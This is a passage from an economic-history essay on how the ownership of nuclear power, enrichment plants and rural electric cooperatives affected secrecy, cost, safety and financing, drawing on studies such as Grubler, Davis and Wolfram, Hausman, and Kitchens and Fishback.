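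The evidence on how far this weakened safety is mixed. A columnist in Public Utilities Fortnightly who had covered the AEC as a reporter sees no evidence that its regulation was less than scrupulous. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as official historians of the AEC's successor, also credit the AEC's staff with demanding high standards over the industry's protests. The heat limits the AEC imposed after the Idaho tests forced some plants to reduce power. There is damning evidence about what the AEC disclosed and its habit of approving first and resolving doubts later, but much less evidence that a licensed power station actually harmed the public.

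By the early 1970s critics wanted the roles separated, and President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the break-up to a law of October 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian plants. Another agency took over research and weapons, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The government's own weapons plants remained largely outside the new regulator's authority.

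### A plan for an international owner

In early 1946, while Congress was debating who should own atomic energy in the United States, the State Department was considering whether any country should own it. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked for advice from a board led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas. The other members were executives of Monsanto, General Electric and a Bell telephone company.

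Their report, published in March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could run only less dangerous activities, such as research reactors, under licence. The board rejected a system in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked that they kept the promise. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a weapon, so inspectors would have to detect a small diversion, or a change of intention, inside a lawful factory.

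The authority's ownership of the plants would make violations easier to detect. If no country could lawfully have an enrichment plant, finding one would be enough to prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing the nearest ones. If a country did seize them, the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it had a usable stock of bombs. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages.

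President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. He was uneasy about international ownership of mines, and called for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement.

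Acheson and Lilienthal thought the demand over the veto was a mistake, but it probably did not decide the matter. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and either version of the plan would have put foreign managers inside the Soviet economy while the Americans kept their bombs until late in the process. It also didn't help that, in the summer of 1946, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific and Congress passed an Act that barred sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries or companies own, the system Lilienthal's board had considered inadequate.

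### Britain, France and the Soviet Union

In January 1947, a small committee of ministers in Britain's Labour government decided to build an atomic bomb. The government spent nearly £100 million without telling Parliament what the money was for, and Winston Churchill found out only when he returned to office in 1951. Britain first tested a bomb in October 1952. In 1954 Parliament moved the work from a government department to the Atomic Energy Authority, a state enterprise with its own board and public money. Two years later the Authority opened Calder Hall, the first nuclear station to supply electricity on an industrial scale, although its main product was plutonium for weapons.

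Two older plutonium reactors stood on the same site, called Windscale. They were cooled by air, which blew through the core and out of tall chimneys. Ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop them, and the Authority pushed the reactors beyond their intended uses. In October 1957 operators heated one to release energy stored in its graphite, a routine procedure, but their instruments did not show the hottest places. The core caught fire and burned until they flooded it with water. Expensive chimney filters, added at the insistence of the physicist John Cockcroft, caught much of the radioactivity. The government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles, and later estimates put the number of resulting cancers as high as about 240.

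The head of the Authority's own weapons work led the inquiry. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and did not want Congress to read the full report, so he published a summary that put much of the blame on the operators. A 1959 law created an outside inspectorate for nuclear power stations but exempted the Authority's own sites.

The Soviet programme was the most isolated, and only the party leaders who set its targets could check it. A directorate under Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief, used prisoners to build its plants and tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from stolen American designs. In 1953 the directorate became a ministry, with the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building. It ran closed towns that did not appear on maps. In 1954 it connected a small reactor to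 the electricity grid, before Britain did. It dumped radioactive waste in the Techa river, where villagers got their drinking water, and later helped develop the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl.

These releases of radioactivity took place at state-owned plants:

| Place and date | What happened | What the public learned then | When a fuller account appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, December 1949 | Deliberate release, to test ways of detecting Soviet plants | Nothing | 1986 |
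| Mayak, Soviet Union, September 1957 | A tank of waste exploded | Nothing about the cause | 1989 |
| Windscale, October 1957 | Reactor fire | The fire and the milk ban, within days | 1988 |

General Electric was running Hanford in 1949, so having a private operator made no difference to the secrecy. Elections didn't ensure a prompt account either, as full disclosure took about three decades in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union alike. But British farmers at least knew why they were pouring away their milk, while Soviet officials moved some 10,000 people from around Mayak without telling them why.

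The accidents also expose an assumption in Hart and colleagues' model. In the model, public ownership protects quality because the official in charge wants what is good for the public, but the officials in charge at Windscale and Mayak wanted plutonium. A production target can undermine safety as much as the pursuit of profit can, and the government that sets the target has its own reasons to hide the consequences.

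France founded its Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) in October 1945. The CEA reported directly to the head of government and had unusual freedom over its spending. Its scientists and a few officials prepared for a bomb through a series of short-lived governments in the 1950s. Parliament funded plutonium reactors but never held a clear vote on building a weapon, and France tested one in February 1960. France's nuclear safety experts worked inside the CEA until 2002.

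France's CEA met resistance from another state enterprise, Électricité de France (EDF). The CEA favoured its own gas-cooled reactors, which also suited plutonium production, while EDF had to sell the electricity and came to prefer an American design. In 1969 the government sided with EDF. Although the state owned both organisations, it had not given the CEA every decision, and EDF had the engineers and the motive to challenge the CEA's figures.

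### Selling the enrichment plants

The United States kept uranium enrichment under government ownership long after private companies owned reactors. In 1993 the government moved its two working plants, in Ohio and Kentucky, to a new government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and in July 1998 it sold the company to private investors for about $1.9 billion.

By then USEC also had a diplomatic role as the sole buyer under a 1993 agreement with Russia. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sell it to America as reactor fuel over 20 years. Every delivery took bomb material out of Russia at a time when the guards there often went unpaid, but it also replaced fuel that USEC could have made itself.

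If USEC had idle capacity and could produce another unit of enrichment for $70, while the Russian contract cost $90 a unit, each Russian unit would reduce its profit by $20. At 5.5 million units a year, roughly what the agreement envisaged, its annual profit would be $110 million lower because it did what the government wanted. These prices are invented, but USEC did face this conflict. The economist Joseph Stiglitz had warned of it inside the Clinton administration and opposed the sale. In 1999 USEC threatened to give up its role unless the government compensated it, then stayed on without the money. In 2002 the two governments approved prices tied to the market, which eased the problem.

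The agreement remained in force after the sale, and Russia completed its deliveries in 2013. The government could also appoint another buyer at short notice. But the sale gave a private company bargaining power over a disarmament programme, for a price that was small compared with what the government had spent on the plants.

USEC fared worse as a business. It closed the Ohio plant in 2001 and the Kentucky plant in 2013. Both used gaseous diffusion, the wartime method, which needed enormous amounts of electricity, while European competitors used far more efficient centrifuges. USEC had inherited this handicap from the Department of Energy, which cancelled its own centrifuge programme in 1985 in favour of lasers. USEC abandoned the laser project in 1999. It then spent heavily on a new centrifuge, failed to win a $2 billion federal loan guarantee, and relied partly on government support to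 continue the work. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy, with its old shareholders owning 5 per cent.

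## Which organisations built nuclear plants cheaply and ran them safely?

Private utilities in the United States and state monopolies in France and Britain were ordering large reactors by the early 1970s. Construction accounts for most of the cost of a reactor's electricity and requires different skills from running the reactor safely for 40 years. Economists can study how ownership affects operation by following the same reactor through a change of owner, but they have to compare whole countries to study how ownership affects construction.

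### One buyer or dozens

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. Few companies owned more than one or two. They bought from four manufacturers and hired various engineering firms, so many plants were largely new designs. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

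France had one buyer, the state enterprise EDF. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government announced orders for 13 million kilowatts of reactors within two years, based on a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. EDF bought them in series and managed the construction itself. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that when an engineer suggested an improvement, the company filed it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, gives these building times:

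| French series | Reactors | Capacity of each (megawatts) | Average building time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 |

French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in an American sample. But costs rose in France too. Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's investment each year among those under construction, assuming that spending on each one rose to a peak and then fell. His best estimate is that the cost per kilowatt rose from about 4,200 francs in the mid-1970s to 14,500 for the last series, at 1998 prices. At the exchange rate he uses elsewhere, that is roughly $850 to $2,900 in 2008 dollars.

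Grubler attributes most of the increase to design changes. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to supply more of the parts, and the CEA, the state's nuclear research body, wanted a wholly French reactor, which became the troublesome N4. Because there was a single buyer, one bad forecast also affected the whole programme. In 1973 a government commission expected France to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but actual use was 430 billion. EDF had to export much of its output, and by the end of the 1980s it owed about 230 billion francs.

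Britain had a state buyer but no standard design. In 1965 the Central Electricity Generating Board chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British type cooled by carbon dioxide. Competing private consortiums built the first five stations to three different designs, with one of the five built for the Scottish electricity board. The consortium building the first, Dungeness B, collapsed in 1969, and the station did not produce electricity until 1983. The other stations of this type took about 8 to 15 years to build.

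South Korea came closest to what EDF had intended. It first imported complete foreign reactors, then gradually took over design and manufacture. A single utility, majority-owned by the state for most of this period, ordered and ran all the reactors. According to the essay that describes the American increase, Korean costs before interest fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997. They then rose to between $1,762 and $2,061 for the larger model that followed.

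State ownership alone did not keep construction cheap in Britain. Repeating a design and managing the work directly seem to have mattered more, and a private company could do both. Grubler cites an American study which found that builders learned less from experience when the utility left construction to an outside firm, especially if the contract reimbursed the firm's costs. Duke Power, a private utility in the Carolinas that engineered and built its own plants, had some of the lowest costs in the country. But few American utilities were large enough to build their own plants, and a national monopoly could more easily order the same reactor ten times.

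### Which costs, and which reactors?

The Korean figures come from a dispute over whether nuclear power naturally becomes more expensive as countries build more of it. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of their paper, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the steep rise in American costs as an outlier and concludes that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

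They measured overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder could finish it in one night and so paid no interest during construction. This makes it easier to compare labour and materials, but leaves out much of the penalty for building slowly. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt, and the builder spends the money evenly over the construction period. With interest, the total is approximately:

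| Building time | Interest at 3% | Interest at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4,300 | $4,900 |
| 12 years | $4,800 | $6,600 |

A state enterprise that borrows at 3 per cent has an advantage that doesn't appear in overnight cost, which excludes interest. This advantage isn't entirely a saving to society, because taxpayers carry the risk.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticised that paper for omitting interest and for its choice of reactors. Some of the early American reactors had capacities of only tens of megawatts, so their falling costs reveal little about plants of 1,000 megawatts. From the 1970s onwards, South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs appeared to decline, and its figures came from the utility, without an independent audit. The French figures came from the national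 audit office, which counted €73 billion of construction costs. Koomey and colleagues added €10 billion for engineering and other expenses that the auditors left out, and €23 billion of interest.

The estimated rise in French costs depends a good deal on which accounts are used. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015), by Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, used the audit office's figures and found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. It also found that costs fell as EDF repeated reactors of the same size and type. Grubler, who had produced the best-known earlier estimate, was among the critics of the audit figures. Even so, both analyses attribute much of the increase to the move to new designs.

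Koomey and colleagues are right that overnight costs make slow projects look better than they were. But the differences between countries are evidence against the idea that nuclear power must become more expensive wherever it is built. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that overnight costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. State-owned companies there build reactors in five to six years, with cheap loans and guaranteed electricity prices. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imports. China had steady orders and a growing market as well as state ownership, so we can't tell from its record how much state ownership contributed.

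### A public builder defaults

The Washington Public Power Supply System was a joint agency of local public utilities in Washington State, governed largely by part-time directors from those utilities. In the 1970s it began building five large reactors, using designs from three manufacturers. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to nearly $24 billion by 1981, when a state senate inquiry named mismanagement as the most important cause. High interest rates and changing safety rules also contributed, and demand for electricity did not grow as expected.

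The Washington Public Power Supply System set out to build five reactors, only one of which ever opened. A federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, backed the debt for the first three. For the other two, 88 municipal enterprises, cooperatives and other local utilities had promised to pay whether or not the plants ever produced electricity. The Supply System stopped work on both in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's municipal utilities had lacked the legal power to make such promises. The following month the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

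The lenders had relied on the promise of payment and had little reason to examine the plants. Private utilities could also make similar mistakes. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 because of the cost of its Seabrook reactors, one of which it never finished. Both organisations had taken on projects that were too large for them.

### What changed when American reactors were sold

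Until 1998, traditional utilities owned every American power reactor. Under rate-of-return regulation, a utility whose reactor broke down could usually charge customers for the more expensive electricity it produced or bought as a replacement. As states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that received only the market price. The buyers often bought several plants, and the three largest came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

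Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied the effect on output with monthly records from 1970 to 2009. They measured each reactor's output as a percentage of what it would produce if it ran at its design capacity all the time. In simplified form, their estimate comes from

output = β × sold + reactor effect + month effect + age + error,

where "sold" is 1 once a reactor has left its utility and 0 before that. The reactor and month effects remove lasting differences between plants and changes common to the whole industry. As in Bogart's comparison of nationalised railways, β measures how much more output rose at the reactors that changed hands than at the others.

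It rose by about 10 percentage points, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. At average wholesale prices, the extra electricity was worth $2.5 billion a year. The reactors that utilities sold had performed worse than the rest in the late 1990s, when several were shut for a year or more, so some improvement might have come anyway. But the result was similar when Davis and Wolfram left out the reactors with long shutdowns. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) repeated the analysis with more years of data and again found a substantial effect.

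The sellers were private companies too, so the study compares regulated utilities with firms exposed to market prices. Consolidation explained little of the gain. The main change was that the owner now lost money when the reactor stopped. California had achieved something similar without a sale. From 1988 it paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour, and output rose.

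Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales. Unplanned shutdowns and other disruptions, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the unsold ones. Such events are rare, so the individual estimates are imprecise.

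Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the unplanned shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that safety improved is therefore fairly weak, but neither study found that safety got worse, even though the reactors ran for more of the year.

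### When does lost output protect the public?

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour earns $1.44 million a day and saves only about $170,000 a day on fuel when it stops. A 60-day shutdown therefore costs its owner about $76 million, plus repairs. If $5 million of maintenance reduces the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points, it saves the owner $7.6 million on average, so the work is worth doing. Hausman thinks this incentive explains why output and safety could improve together.

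The calculation is different for a disaster, because bankruptcy limits what the owner can lose. Suppose another $5 million of work would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 5,000. The work is worth $20 million to society but only $600,000 to an owner who can lose at most $3 billion before going bankrupt, so the owner will not do it unless required to. Hausman's data cannot measure the risk of such a disaster directly. She also warns that her explanation depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expects to retire a plant soon has less to lose from neglecting it.

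Reluctance to lose output can also make plants less safe, because some inspections require a shutdown. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering it to shut down by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision to allow the delay.

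### Three accidents

A subsidiary of General Public Utilities, a private utility group, ran Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

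The same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake but noticed it in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not. President Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the utility had trained its operators poorly and lacked the expertise to run the plant. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and failing to learn from those already operating.

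State institutes linked to the Soviet nuclear weapons ministry designed the reactors at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, and the Ministry of Power and Electrification ran them. On 26 April 1986 operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. They let the reactor's power fall to an unstable low level and withdrew most of the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections at the ends of the rods briefly increased the reaction, and the reactor exploded.

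Soviet officials at first told the International Atomic Energy Agency that operators at Chernobyl had broken the rules. In 1992 the agency's safety advisers revised that account to give more weight to the reactor's design. Tests at a Lithuanian reactor had revealed the problem with the control rods in 1983, but the designers had neither fixed it nor made sure that operators understood it. The safety inspectorate belonged to the same state and could not force powerful ministries to act.

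Fukushima Daiichi belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private regional monopoly. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the plant, which could withstand a wave of about 6 metres. Without electricity for cooling, three reactors melted down. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences. They did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the disaster.

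In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and Tokyo Electric, the private company that ran the plant. The regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. It depended on the industry's expertise and repeatedly let companies delay safety improvements. Another private company, Tohoku Electric, owned the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of similar height. Tohoku's engineers had insisted on building the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

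Three accidents are far too few to rank the forms of ownership, especially since the reactors differed so much. Chernobyl released far more radioactivity than Three Mile Island partly because it had no comparable containment building. Before each accident, somebody in the industry had identified the danger, but no outside body with the power to close the plant acted on the warning. An independent regulator might have been able to do so under either private or state ownership.

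### Inspectors from rival plants

The Kemeny commission also told the industry to set and enforce its own standards. In December 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta that they fund through membership fees. Every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years, for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches operators at work, reviews maintenance and training, and interviews managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a poorly run company has to face competitors who know its grades.

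Nuclear utilities have good reasons to care about safety at each other's plants. After Three Mile Island, they expected that another accident anywhere would bring new rules or closures for all of them, and under the Price-Anderson Act they would share the bill for damages. The industry also created an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a bad INPO grade raises a member's premiums as well as embarrassing it.

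Pressure from other companies, through INPO, helped remove the heads of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but only after the public regulator, the NRC, had closed the plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's management was still failing, and early in 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired.

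*Nuclear News*, an industry magazine, credits INPO with spurring a rapid improvement in reliability. The median American reactor produced 68.2 per cent of its design output in 1987–89 and 91.2 per cent in 2017–19. Operators were also gaining experience, and market pressure increased from the late 1990s, so the trend alone doesn't show how much INPO contributed. Wolak and Taylor count INPO among the reasons for the industry's relative success in managing risk, but warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between safety and companies' financial interests. INPO works partly because companies share information about their failures, which they may be less willing to do when they compete.

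### The state returns as investor

High construction costs have brought governments back into nuclear finance. France sold a minority of EDF's shares in 2005 for about €32 each. In 2022, cracked pipes kept many of EDF's reactors shut, while the government made the company sell more electricity at a capped price to protect consumers. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year. The state, which already owned about 84 per cent of the company, bought the remaining shares at €12 each, for about €9.7 billion in total, and regained full ownership in June 2023.

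Full ownership let the government use EDF for public purposes without answering to other shareholders, but it did not make reactors cheaper. EDF's Flamanville 3 reactor started supplying electricity in December 2024, 12 years late. Its cost had risen from an initial €3.3 billion to about €13 billion before interest.

In Britain, EDF and a Chinese state company agreed in 2016 to build Hinkley Point C and bear the risk of cost overruns. By January 2024 the estimated cost had risen from £18 billion to £31–34 billion at 2015 prices. Investors would not accept the same terms for the next plant, Sizewell C. When the government approved that project in July 2025, at an estimated £38 billion, it took the largest stake, 44.9 per cent. A Canadian pension manager, the energy company Centrica, EDF and an infrastructure investor took the rest, and a state fund is lending most of the money.

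Sizewell C's owners can charge electricity customers during construction, which adds about £1 a month to a typical household's bill. This reduces the interest that accumulates before the plant opens, but customers pay for years before they receive any electricity from it. Customers and taxpayers also carry much of the risk that fell on the owners at Hinkley Point C.

The United States had a similar experience with private builders. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 because of overruns at two projects in the South. One was in South Carolina, where a private utility and its state-owned partner abandoned the project after spending about $9 billion. In October 2025 the federal government agreed a partnership with Westinghouse and its owners, the investment manager Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco. The government promised to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse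 reactors and to help with permits.

In return for committing to the full $80 billion of construction, the US government would receive 20 per cent of any money Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. It could also require Westinghouse to sell shares to the public by January 2029 if the company is likely to be worth at least $30 billion. At that value, the government's interest would be worth 20 per cent of the $12.5 billion above $17.5 billion, or $2.5 billion. This is small compared with the cost of the reactors, but it gives the government a financial interest in a company whose designs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must judge. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

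## Where did non-profits and cooperatives succeed, and what limited them?

Non-profits and cooperatives tested equipment, wrote technical rules and brought electricity to farms that private utilities had passed over, but they rarely raised the money for a large network by themselves. Similarly, American nuclear companies had a non-profit, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspect their plants, but companies and public bodies built them.

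### Why a founder might give up the profits

In 1980 Henry Hansmann explained non-profits as a response to what he called contract failure, where buyers can't check that they got what they paid for. Someone who pays a charity to feed strangers abroad, for example, can't see whether the food arrives. The owner of an ordinary company could keep the money, but the managers of a non-profit may not pocket the surplus, so they have less to gain by cheating. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, in the Columbia Law Review, still calls this the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist.

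Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose the non-profit form. Customers pay a price P in advance. The founder then chooses the quality q, which costs c(q) to provide, and no court can tell whether it is good enough. Each unit by which quality falls short of an ideal level q* costs the founder b, in reputation or conscience. The founder of a company keeps the remaining cash and maximises

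P − c(q) − b(q* − q).

The founder of a non-profit can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays. A dollar of these is worth d to the founder, where d is less than 1. That founder maximises

d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q).

The company's founder improves quality until the marginal cost, c′(q), equals b, while the non-profit's founder continues until it equals b/d. Since b/d is larger than b, and each improvement costs more than the last, the non-profit provides higher quality. Customers expect this and pay the non-profit more.

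Whether the higher price makes up for the lost cash depends on how much money is involved. In an invented example, let c(q) = q²/2, b = 1, d = ½ and q* = 2, and suppose customers pay 2 less for each missing unit of quality. The company then provides a quality of 1 and the non-profit a quality of 2.

| Price customers would pay for ideal quality | Founder's gain from a company | Founder's gain from a non-profit |
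|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the founder prefers the company even though customers would get a better product from the non-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. They add that the promise is worthless if the founder can collect the money and then convert the organisation into a company.

Glaeser and Shleifer cite nursing homes, where for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than non-profit ones. But *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the method of comparing what for-profit and non-profit managers would personally gain from cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer also suggested that the Gemological Institute of America, which grades diamonds, was a non-profit partly to reassure buyers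 that sellers could not corrupt it. But in 2005 the institute dismissed four laboratory employees after investigating allegations that dealers had paid for better grades.

A non-profit also has no owners to supervise its managers. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, found that senior staff had gained considerable control over hospitals, museums, universities and churches. He thinks these organisations still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. A non-profit that ran a country's only railway network would not face that pressure.

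### Growing without shares

The model leaves out start-up costs, the main difficulty in building a railway or a power system. Unlike a corporation, a non-profit has no shares to sell, so it has to grow from gifts, surpluses and loans, and lenders usually want someone else's money to absorb losses before theirs does.

Suppose a non-profit wants to build a $100 million power system, and lenders will provide $60 million if it finds the other $40 million. A corporation might raise the $40 million within a few months by selling shares. The non-profit has a gift of $10 million, invests it at 5 per cent, and adds $2 million a year from its existing work. It needs almost ten years to reach $40 million, if the system's price doesn't rise. OpenAI's non-profit faced a similar problem when it needed more computing power.

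A cooperative can raise money a little more easily than a non-profit, because its members can pay to join and promise to buy the service. But the people who most need one are often those whom companies have judged too poor or too scattered to serve.

### Electricity for five dollars a member

In 1930 only about one in ten American farms had electricity, compared with nearly nine in ten nonfarm homes. Utilities estimated that lines to farms would cost as much as $2,000 a mile, with few customers along each mile to pay for them. Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) adds that by the 1930s many utilities belonged to large holding companies and had little fear that a rival would serve rural areas first.

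President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, with $100 million to lend or grant. A committee of private utilities offered to take the whole sum. According to the REA's *Rural Lines—USA*, the committee also said that very few farms needing electricity for major work were without it, when 89 per cent of farms had no supply. Morris Cooke, the agency's first head, rejected the proposal. He received few applications from companies and thought the rural rates in them were far too high. In 1936 Congress told the agency to prefer public bodies and non-profit associations. About 90 per cent of the money it lent went to cooperatives.

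Local farmers organised the cooperatives, usually without pay. They marked possible routes on road maps and tried to sign up three members per mile of line, at $5 each. One organiser in South Carolina sometimes had to accept $2 in cash and a promissory note for the other $3. The agency drafted a model state law that gave each member one vote in electing the board. The law also exempted cooperatives from state rate regulation, on the theory that customers who owned their supplier would regulate it themselves.

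*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that the typical project had 250 miles of line and about 800 customers, and needed $230,000 in loans. Eight hundred joining fees came to $4,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount borrowed. The government lent the money for 25 years at around 3 per cent. It also helped negotiate wholesale power, trained the managers, and designed lines with poles twice as far apart, which reduced the cost to about $850 a mile. Most cooperatives bought their electricity from existing power stations, so they did not have to build their own, which would have been the most expensive part of the system.

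The table uses figures from the Rural Electrification Administration's *A Brief History of the Rural Electric and Telephone Programs* (1990).

| Year | Farms with electricity | Farms with a telephone |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 11.6% | No figure |
| 1940 | 30.4% | 25% |
| 1945 | 45.7% | 32% |
| 1950 | 77.2% | 38% |
| 1953 | 90.8% | 45% |
| 1976 | 98.6% | 92% |

To estimate the effects of the early loans, Kitchens and Fishback tracked 1,377 mostly rural counties through the 1930s. The agency favoured places near existing power lines, where repayment was more likely, so they controlled for each county's distance from lines and power stations in 1935, as well as for other New Deal spending. They also tested whether the loans were associated with changes in the 1920s, before the programme existed, and found that they were not.

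The average loan in counties that received one was $77 per farm, at 1967 prices. By 1939, a loan of that size had made a county's farm output about 3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the value of its farmland and buildings nearly 5 per cent higher. It also accounted for about 13 per cent of the fall in infant mortality. Effects outside farming were generally small. Lewis and Severnini studied a longer period in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* and found that the benefits exceeded the costs even in sparsely populated areas. The private utilities had therefore turned down lines that were worth building, though those lines might not have made them money. Neither study shows that a cooperative ran a line better than a company with the same loan would have.

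### How much was the subsidy worth?

A cooperative borrowing $230,000 at the agency's rate of about 3 per cent repaid $1,091 a month, compared with $1,345 at 5 per cent, the usual rate on farm mortgages. Over 25 years, this subsidy was worth about $43,000 at the time of the loan, or 19 per cent of the amount borrowed. Kitchens and Fishback put it at up to 26 per cent if private lenders would have charged 6 per cent. But the cooperatives repaid almost all the money they borrowed. At the end of 1942, fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers were behind on principal and more than half were ahead of schedule.

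The agency's own history credits the availability of capital, new construction methods and the cooperatives themselves, rather than low interest rates. The agency had an interest in defending its record, but borrowers' costs support its claim about interest rates. Wholesale power made up about three-quarters of a typical borrower's payments. Even if loan repayments were all of the remaining quarter, a rate of 5 per cent would have raised total costs by only about 6 per cent. Getting a loan at all mattered much more. Farmers in North Carolina had tried to form electric cooperatives before 1935 but could not find the money, and the country had only 33 in 1930.

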